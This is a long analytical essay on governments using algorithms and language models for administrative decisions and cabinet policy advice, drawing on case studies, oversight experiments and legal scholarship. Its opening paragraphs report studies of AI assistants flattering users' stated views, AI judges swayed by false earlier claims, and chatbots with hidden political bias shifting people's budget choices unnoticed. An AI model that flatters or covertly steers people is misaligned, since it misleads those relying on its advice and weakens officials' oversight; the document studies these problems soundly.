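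When a decision depends on values, researchers cannot score a model's advice as right or wrong, but they can check whether it leans one way. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. The participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as more balanced. The study measured how American readers perceived the answers in early 2025, so it cannot show how a 2026 model would lean on, for example, Emirati water policy.

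A slant in advice matters more if it influences the people taking the advice. Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having about 300 Americans act as mayors and divide a city budget while talking to a chatbot, which in some cases had a hidden liberal or conservative bias. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people shifted their spending towards the chatbot's side whatever their own party, and mostly did not notice. The researchers deliberately made the bias strong, so a milder, unintended one might have less effect.

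The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, found that models expressed different political views when forced to pick from a list than when they answered freely. It tested older models. Newer ones look steadier on factual questions, since the models' forecasts in Vivalt's study barely changed when the request was repeated or reworded. That doesn't show they are as steady on questions of value.

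Models may also adapt to what the asker seems to believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. A November 2026 study, *Grounded but Not Immune*, suggests that the problem persists. In its tests of AI agents that judge whether work is correct, a false claim from an earlier check could change an agent's verdict even though the agent could inspect the evidence. Telling agents to ignore earlier claims was an imperfect fix because it also removed helpful corrections. A briefing that begins "the department's lawyers are satisfied" could have a similar effect on an AI adviser.

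Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If the UAE's 32 advisers run on one or two underlying models, ministers should not treat their agreement as 32 separate opinions.

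### Do officials follow the machine too readily?

Experiments have not always found automation bias, the usual worry about officials who receive machine advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments run in the Netherlands. Participants made a staffing decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance, which other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

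The 605 people in the first experiment followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither selective adherence nor a bias towards the algorithm. That experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suspect that officials had become more alert to discrimination.

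These participants considered a made-up case in which the contradictory evidence was easy to see. Dutch benefits staff had a harder job, because they could not see why the model had picked a family. The experiments therefore show that officials can resist bad advice when the evidence against it is visible.

In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. Their behaviour was closer to selective adherence, in that they trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these might catch an absurd recommendation, but they would also ignore a correct one that challenged a prejudice.

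From 2014, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on their answers to 24 questions. The group determined what help a person could get, and people in the third group got very little. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The foundation said the reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the program was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling.

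A low override rate is hard to interpret on its own, as Justice Kagan noted in the phone charges case. But officials in Poland rarely overrode the algorithm for reasons that had little to do with the merits of each case.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied Virginia, where judges sentencing people for felonies received a score for the risk of reoffending. The judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, although the state had introduced the scores partly to send fewer people to prison. An earlier version of the study found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

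Much of the disagreement concerned young defendants. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, so the program rated young people as high-risk, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, an aim the score left out. Stevenson and Doleac argued that such conflicts may have led earlier studies to exaggerate how badly judges predict. The bail study may have exaggerated this too, though probably less, because New York's legal test is narrower.

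A government therefore has to judge oversight by whether officials reject the bad recommendations and keep the good ones, not by how often they say no. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people were better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. As models improve at tasks with a right answer, an official's corrections are more likely to make the result worse.

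### Officials working with language models

A language model writes an argument along with its answer, which gives an official more to check but could also persuade them. There is still little field evidence on this. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Walsh and Nugent, 2025) reports an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff who used AI on a document comprehension task finished 34% faster, and human graders scored their answers 17% higher. AI did not bring the same benefit on a data analysis task. The experiment used models from early 2025 or before, and data analysis is one of the skills that has improved most since.

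Whether machine advice is worth having seems to depend on its accuracy. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which Valerio Capraro and colleagues gave people questions on which they often accepted an AI's wrong answers. With the AI's advice, the share who admitted that they did not know fell from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for correct answers barely helped. The result shows that people put up little resistance when an AI is wrong, but these people were not officials, and the result does not show how often an AI is wrong.

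Expertise should help officials correct bad advice, but ministers and legislators seldom have it on every subject. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasoning with the official justifications for Romanian laws. It argues that a model is more likely to invent a fact on a subject that its training data covered poorly, that a reviewer who doesn't know the field checks whether the text is well organised and misses the invention, and that a busy legislator then relies on it. The same arrangement worked adequately on well-documented subjects.

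Some work is hard to check this way because its value lies in how officials reach a decision. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) looked at child welfare, where caseworkers revisit their judgements as they talk to families and colleagues. Models could find relevant information in the files but did not reproduce that process.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

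Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments have drawn the wrong conclusion from evidence like this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

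Green first objects that the policies assume people can spot a machine's errors and override it when they should, while the experiments mostly suggest that people cannot do this reliably. He also objects to the policies' political effects. A promise of human oversight makes a faulty tool look safe, so an agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. When the tool does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who failed to catch the mistake.

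Before an agency buys anything, he would require it to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The Polish case strongly supports Green. Officials could correct the program, and that power made the system easier to defend but changed almost nothing. The Virginia case supports him less well, because judges there did use their discretion, and for a reason many people would endorse. Their oversight didn't make the sentences safer, but it preserved a value that the program had left out.

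Green's remedy also works better for some kinds of advice than others. The Department for Transport could run a blind test because people can roughly agree on which themes a response mentions. An agency using AI to recommend a pension age could test whether the model's facts were right, but not whether the recommended age was. In that case, Green's demand for public approval would matter more than his demand for evidence.

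### Designs that help

The best-supported change is to have people form an opinion before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who had to swap an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These three designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but people still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an agency that chooses software by asking staff what they like may pick the wrong one.

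Forming an opinion before seeing a machine's advice can also make people less likely to accept good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. The method keeps the human view independent but does not make people better at knowing which view to trust.

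With SweetREX, reviewers saw the model's answer first and had to write more to keep a regulation than to delete it. For a consultation tool, staff could easily add an independent check by coding a random sample of responses without seeing the tool's answers. This would give the agency an unbiased estimate of the tool's error rate and a fresh sense of what people wrote.

It also helps to focus officials' checks on what the machine does worst. After its tests, the Department for Transport made checking individual responses optional and concentrated on the list of themes, because the tool had missed a quarter of the themes that people found. Reviewers read a random sample of responses, which takes one to five hours per hundred, and can add or merge themes. Vivalt's results suggest that officials could similarly look hardest at forecasts with wide ranges, although this would not catch wrong forecasts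 with narrow ranges.

None of the experiments on first opinions involved ministers or long policy papers, and all used AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to spot. Officials can form a first opinion only if they still know the subject. This is one reason *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, advises them to keep the capacity to do the work without the model.

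## What the cases share, where they differ, and what carries over to national policy advice

The nine cases range from a budget formula in a US statute to AI advisers in a cabinet. On the five-step scale, the machine calculates at step 1, classifies at step 2, recommends at step 3, drafts at step 4 and decides at step 5.

| Case | Step | Legal basis | Who could contest it | How the error surfaced | What ended or changed it |
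|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US automatic budget cuts, 1985 | 1, though the result bound the President | Statute | A congressman and a union sued, but the law barred review of the forecasts | A lawsuit within hours, which succeeded against the official and not the formula | Supreme Court ruling in 1986, new laws in 1987 and 1990 |
| Arkansas care hours, 2016 | 5 | A rule whose public notice left out the algorithm | Each recipient | A lawyer had the algorithm's designer rework a case by hand | State court ban in 2018, a new rule, then a new method in 2019 |
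| Robodebt, Australia, 2015 | 5 | None for averaging income | Each recipient, at first in a tribunal that did not publish its rulings | Tribunal rulings in 2017, then lawsuits | Government concession in 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefit model, 2013 | 5 for automatic approvals, 2 for the rest | Benefits law, which did not justify using nationality | Parents, but only over the repayment | A regulator's investigation | Shutdown in 2020 |
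| England's exam grades, 2020 | 5 | A minister's direction to the regulator | Mainly schools, on behalf of a group of pupils | Results day | Withdrawal after four days |
| Italian teacher placements, 2015 | 5 | Statutory placement rules | Each teacher | Lower-ranked colleagues got better posts | Court rulings in 2017 and 2019 |
| US humanities grants, 2025 | 2 | None for DOGE's role | Grant recipients and scholarly groups | A judge ordered a proper search of the records | Ruling in May 2026, now on appeal |
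| SweetREX, United States, 2025 | 4 | Agencies' ordinary rulemaking powers | People a final rule harmed, if they knew about the tool | No confirmed error | Unknown |
| UAE cabinet advisers, 2026 | 3 | Cabinet approval | Nobody directly | No published error | No reported change |

### Courts ruled on authority and secrecy more than on accuracy

Few of the judges considered how well the algorithm worked. The US Supreme Court objected to which official ran the budget formula, an Arkansas judge objected to a missing public notice, and the court in The Hague objected to the secrecy around SyRI. The federal court in Idaho was unusual in holding that a care-budget tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The rulings are therefore a good guide to who must hold a power and what the state must disclose, but they offer little help in deciding how accurate an algorithm must be.

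People made most of the damaging choices, often in places the public would not think to look. Arkansas officials fixed the care hours in a table, Australian officials divided a year's income by 26, and a DOGE employee typed "at all" into a prompt. The target for England's exam grades was public, but hardly anyone could have worked out from it how an excellent pupil at a weak school would fare. Coding errors also did harm, especially in Arkansas, but most of the harm would have occurred without them.

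Several schemes also treated a lack of response as an answer, so whoever objected had to do the work of challenging the outcome. Michigan took silence as proof of fraud and Australia took it as proof of a debt, while the US phone charge took effect if the regulator did nothing for 14 days.

Courts have mostly held the state responsible for what its machines produce. The judge in the humanities case treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own, and Italy's highest administrative court required the ministry to prove that its program followed the law. But in Australia, the court in *Pintarich* let the tax office disown its letter. Even when the state was liable, though, one person was seldom held responsible. After the exam grading scheme collapsed, the minister could blame the regulator, which could reply that it had acted on the minister's direction.

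A ruling in one place may also change little elsewhere. In 2021 Calo and Citron noted that New York was still using the algorithm that Arkansas recipients had fought in court.

### The disagreement over discretion

Germany generally bars full automation where a decision involves discretion. France allows it if officials fix the criteria in advance, as does Australia for disability insurance. Italy's judges were more open to such automation than its parliament has since been.

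These rules reflect a disagreement about when an official exercises discretion. French and Australian law rest on the assumption that an official can exercise it once, for a whole class of cases, by writing the criteria. Lord Reid thought in *British Oxygen* that an authority must keep some discretion until it has listened to anyone with something new to say.

A language model fits neither approach well. It can respond to an unusual letter, which a decision tree cannot do. But if the model decides how much weight the letter gets, nobody has fixed the outcome in advance, so the usual justification for automating discretion no longer applies. Countries that allow automated discretion have mostly allowed it for programs that leave the machine very little to decide.

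Most of these rules also concern the final decision, although a machine can narrow a choice much earlier. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) defines automated decision-making broadly enough to include a program that only summarises information to give a person options. A minister who picks one of three options from an AI adviser has legally exercised discretion, but the adviser may have left out the option the minister would have preferred.

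### Most automation never reaches a court

These nine mostly troubled cases cannot show what share of such systems work, because people sue when something goes wrong, and a program that pays the right benefit on time produces no court judgment. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, describe routine uses in the United States, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses AI to categorise injury reports from more than 200,000 businesses and the FCC used it to sort 22 million public comments. Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems, according to Das and Ahmed (2026).

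Some failures never reach a court because nobody notices them. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards call this "the harm that is ignorance about harm". They found that at least 29 of the 55 known British government systems had undisclosed or unknown developers. The cases therefore show how automation fails and how long a failure can last, but not how often it fails.

### Coglianese, Lehr and Lai: compare the machine with the people it replaces

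Coglianese and Lai begin with examples of human error: the fumbled US response to COVID-19 in 2020, the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* by tired managers under group pressure, and the 1961 invasion of Cuba, which failed after President Kennedy's circle asked few questions about the risks. They argue that officials forget things, look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and go along with the group. They do not claim that AI would have prevented any of these failures. Even in routine work, decisions on US disability benefits vary markedly from one official to another.

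They conclude that a government should ask whether a tool improves on the present process, even if the tool makes mistakes. When an error is found, correcting one program may also be easier than retraining thousands of people.

The legal part of the argument builds on earlier work by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr. Coglianese and Lai find nothing in existing US doctrine that rules out machine learning, even where it replaces an official's judgement:

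- **Delegation:** Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle, and courts have accepted phrases as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A machine-learning program needs a goal stated in mathematics, which is far more precise.
- **Private suppliers:** Courts worry that private parties will use public power for their own benefit. A program pursues only the goal its operators set, so the risk is manageable if those operators answer to the public.
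- **Due process:** Courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government. A program that reduces both errors and costs should do well on this test.
- **Reasons:** An agency can explain in general terms how it designed the program and what data it used. Courts already defer to agencies on complicated technical analysis.

They attach conditions, including testing, outside review and public involvement when the stakes are high, and warn that a careless agency could still lose in court. Coglianese and Lobel (2024), in *Algorithmic Administration as Constitutional Governance*, go further and suggest that constitutional values may give the public a claim to have government use AI.

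The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on phone charges supports Coglianese and Lai's view that the delegation test is easy to pass. Their argument about mathematical goals applies less well to language models, because it concerned models trained for one defined task. People can give a language model a goal in ordinary words, and the DOGE employee who asked ChatGPT about DEI never defined the term. Coglianese and Lai also expected discrimination claims to be hard to win, because it is hard to show how much weight an algorithm gave to race. In the humanities case, ChatGPT wrote out its reasons and the plaintiffs won on discrimination, although that ruling may be overturned on appeal.

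The argument that people also make mistakes is harder to dismiss. People, not programs, ignored the legal advice on Robodebt and demanded full repayment from Dutch parents over small mistakes. But the same kind of people choose and design the programs, and Robodebt only applied its officials' bad judgement to more cases.

### Calo and Citron: why an agency has power at all

Calo and Citron think that an agency that hands its decisions to software it cannot explain keeps its power without the qualities that justified it. They see this as a deeper problem than whether automation fits existing doctrine. Courts let Congress delegate power to agencies for practical reasons. A few hundred legislators cannot master railways, disease control and nuclear energy, whereas an agency can build up expertise, respond when circumstances change and treat unusual cases differently.

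Calo and Citron accuse Coglianese and Lehr of confusing the legal test with the reasons behind it. They doubt that a program's numerical target counts as an intelligible principle, but even if it does, they argue, Congress gave agencies power expecting them to remain experts. They do not want to abolish agencies or ban the technology, but they want agencies to adopt tools that add to their expertise and flexibility.

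Arkansas fits this argument closely, since senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm. So does the humanities case, in which two men with no relevant experience overrode the work of expert panels. England's exam grades do not fit, because Ofqual compared 11 models, understood the one it chose and explained it in detail, yet more expertise could not have made the minister's target fair to each pupil. An agency can also remain expert while using a model it does not fully understand, provided its staff know where the model fails, as Britain's transport department did after testing its consultation tool.

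The argument needs adjusting for a cabinet, because elected ministers get their power from voters or a parliament and have always relied on people who know more than they do. In return for that power, they owe an explanation of their decisions. A minister who supports a policy only because a model recommended it cannot defend it in parliament, even if the model was right.

### Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards: Parliament never sees the code

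Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that code can regulate people much as a statute does but doesn't get the same scrutiny. They find gaps in scrutiny at three stages in Britain.

Programmers make choices during design and procurement with little outside input. In March 2020 the National Health Service gave the data company Palantir a £1 contract through a fast purchasing route meant for minor deals. The contract became public only after privacy activists asked about it, and the health service later extended it at a cost of £23.5 million. Parliament does not inspect systems before they go into use. Afterwards, courts may defer to the government without examining the software or data, as they often did during the pandemic. Judges can do better, as they did in cases about police facial recognition and the Post Office's faulty Horizon software.

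They propose mandatory impact assessments before the government builds or buys a system. They would also make algorithmic audits part of the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to be open with the court in judicial review.

They doubt that Parliament as it works now could fill the gap, because its agenda is crowded, the government usually has a majority, and committees have little power to stop a system. The Dutch parliament's record supports this doubt, since it passed the SyRI law without meaningful debate. But a month before the exam results came out, a committee of British MPs did call for the exam model to be published. A legislature seems to help most when it can get the details early and show them to outside experts.

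The humanities case gives good support to the proposal on candour, because the government's first set of documents did not mention ChatGPT. But the proposal applies only once someone sues. Ministers have also piloted generative AI for drafting answers to parliamentary questions. If that became routine, AI could draft the reply to an MP who asked what advice a minister had taken from AI.

### What changes when the advice is for a whole country

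If a language model advised a cabinet to raise the state pension age from 66 to 68, that recommendation would differ from most of the nine cases in five ways.

When a model advises on national policy, no individual receives a decision. Ethel Jacobs in Arkansas could ask why her care hours had fallen, and a lawyer could trace the cut to the software. If a model recommends a change to pensions, no pensioner gets a letter about it, so any challenge has to wait for the law that follows.

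Canada's rules make the same distinction. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive even to software that only gives an officer a summary or recommendation about a client. The guide excludes systems that support policy decisions, though it encourages departments to comply voluntarily. The directive therefore covers software that summarises a single visa application, but not software that recommends how many visas the country should issue.

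In most of the nine cases, the people who found the error had lost something or were acting for someone who had. With policy advice, a government would have to pay someone to look for errors.

**People disagree about the goal.** Coglianese and Lai list four conditions for using machine learning: enough money and expertise, a precise goal, plenty of data from similar cases, and conditions stable enough for that data to stay relevant. The pension example does not meet the second condition. Raising the age saves money, but it is harder on people in physically demanding jobs and on those who die young. Before training a statistical model, someone would have to state how much of one aim to give up for another. A language model will answer without anyone stating this, so it may settle the trade-off without any minister noticing. Williamson's target for exam grades was flawed, but it was written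 down, so people could object to it. Ministers could get some of that benefit by setting out two or three sets of priorities and asking the model for a recommendation under each.

**The effects take years to appear.** England's exam model failed within days of the results. The effects of a higher pension age would appear over decades, after the ministers had left office and the government had replaced the model many times. Coglianese and Lai suggest running a new system alongside human decision-makers for a trial period. A government could test the model's facts, calculations and short-term forecasts this way, but it could not compare the same country with and without a higher pension age.

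**The advice is confidential.** Ministers need to be able to discuss bad ideas in private, so publishing everything the model wrote immediately would be a mistake. The SyRI ruling left room for secrecy if there are other safeguards. An independent inspector could see the prompts, the sources and the model's answers, and the government could publish them after some years. The inspector would need complete records, which the judge in the humanities case did not have.

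**Every ministry may use the same model.** Coglianese and Lai count consistency as an advantage, and it usually is for benefit claims, but cabinets rely on disagreement. The finance ministry's economists look for flaws in the pensions ministry's estimates, and they will find fewer if both teams got their figures from the same model. Groupthink, which Coglianese and Lai hope AI can reduce, could get worse if one model advises the whole government.

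### What administrative law can lend

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons from the law on government agencies. He writes about using AI to govern AI, but the comparison applies more widely. An agency knows more about its field than the legislature that created it, and may come to want something different. Legislatures and courts have found ways to use the agency's expertise even though they cannot check every judgement it makes, and he sees no reason to reject expert help just because it comes from a machine. He presents his lessons as preliminary, and the nine cases support some of them better than others.

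He would delegate only specific, limited tasks and have people decide or closely supervise some matters, possibly including military use of autonomous AI. The humanities case shows what can happen without such limits. A loose limit may not hold, as with the US phone charge, where the word "sufficient" allowed the rate to rise steeply without a new vote. A stricter limit can fail too. Congress gave its budget formula exact yearly targets and then had to raise them within two years.

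Caputo also wants AI systems to follow set procedures and give reasons. Courts review agencies in the same way, checking that they considered the evidence and gave their true reasons even when judges cannot tell whether the answer was right. He hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning will reveal more than anyone can learn about an official's mind. Those tools are still imperfect, and without them a language model can easily satisfy a duty to give reasons, as ChatGPT's explanations in the humanities case show. Ministers would do better to write their own reasons and have staff check the model's facts against its sources.

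Public participation, another of his lessons, has a mixed record. People affected by a policy often know things that officials do not, and publishing Robodebt's averaging rule would probably have exposed its flaw. But Arkansas held public hearings and then went back to the same algorithm.

Caputo suggests that an accountable person might still need to accept or reject what an AI proposes. Experience in Poland's job centres weakens the case for this safeguard, because staff there could change the program's result but hardly ever did. The SCHUFA and *New College London* rulings offer a stricter test, in which a court looks at how much the advice influences decisions in practice. A cabinet could apply that test to itself by recording what ministers thought before they read the advice and what they changed afterwards.

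A government cannot control a model the way it controls an agency. A president can often dismiss the head of an agency, and the US Supreme Court based its decision in *Bowsher* on who could dismiss the Comptroller General. A cabinet can stop using a model but cannot discipline it. A company that supplies the model may also decide when and how to change it. The contract then has to provide some of the control that the threat of dismissal provides over officials. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* usefully requires departments that use proprietary software to keep every released version. The government must also retain the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it.

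### Canada's graded assessment

The same directive has required federal departments to assess their systems since 2019, according to Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. The directive is government policy, not a statute. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) notes that Canada's attempt at a general AI law failed, and that a privacy bill tabled in June 2026 deliberately leaves AI out, though it would add some duties on automated decisions.

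A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what it has done to reduce the risk, worth up to 75. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* turns the risk points into a percentage of the maximum, which determines the impact level. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. The department must publish the result. As of 2024, its duties rose with the level:

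| Level | Risk score | Must a human make the final decision? | Outside experts | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | No | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | No | At least one | None |
| III | 51–75% | Yes | At least one | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Yes | At least two | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The deduction can lower a system's level. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it on Level III. If the department has earned 60 of the 75 points for reducing risk, the 95 falls to about 81, or 48%, which puts the system on Level II, where no human has to make the final decision. That may be reasonable for a well-tested system, but the department fills in the form itself.

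The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. On the risk questions, a department that knows little about a model it has bought could therefore get a lower score than one that has investigated and found problems.

The nine cases give the scheme some support. It covers both AI and simple rule-based programs that assist or replace judgement, so it would probably have covered the Arkansas algorithm. It also requires departments to consult their lawyers from the start. Robodebt's officials ignored legal advice, but publishing an assessment would have made that harder. The Dutch scandal exposes a gap, since a tax authority ran the childcare model and the directive does not cover Canada's tax agency.

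To assess an AI that advises a cabinet, the form would need new questions about how many people a policy affects, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take to discover a mistake. Almost a third of the risk points concern data, including whether the system uses personal information. A model that recommended a pension age from published statistics could score low on the data questions and still affect millions of people.

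The top level would also need a different approver. Treasury Board approval works for a benefits program because the ministers on the board do not run it. If the system advises the cabinet, those ministers are its users, so approval should come from outside the government, for example from a parliamentary committee with its own technical staff.
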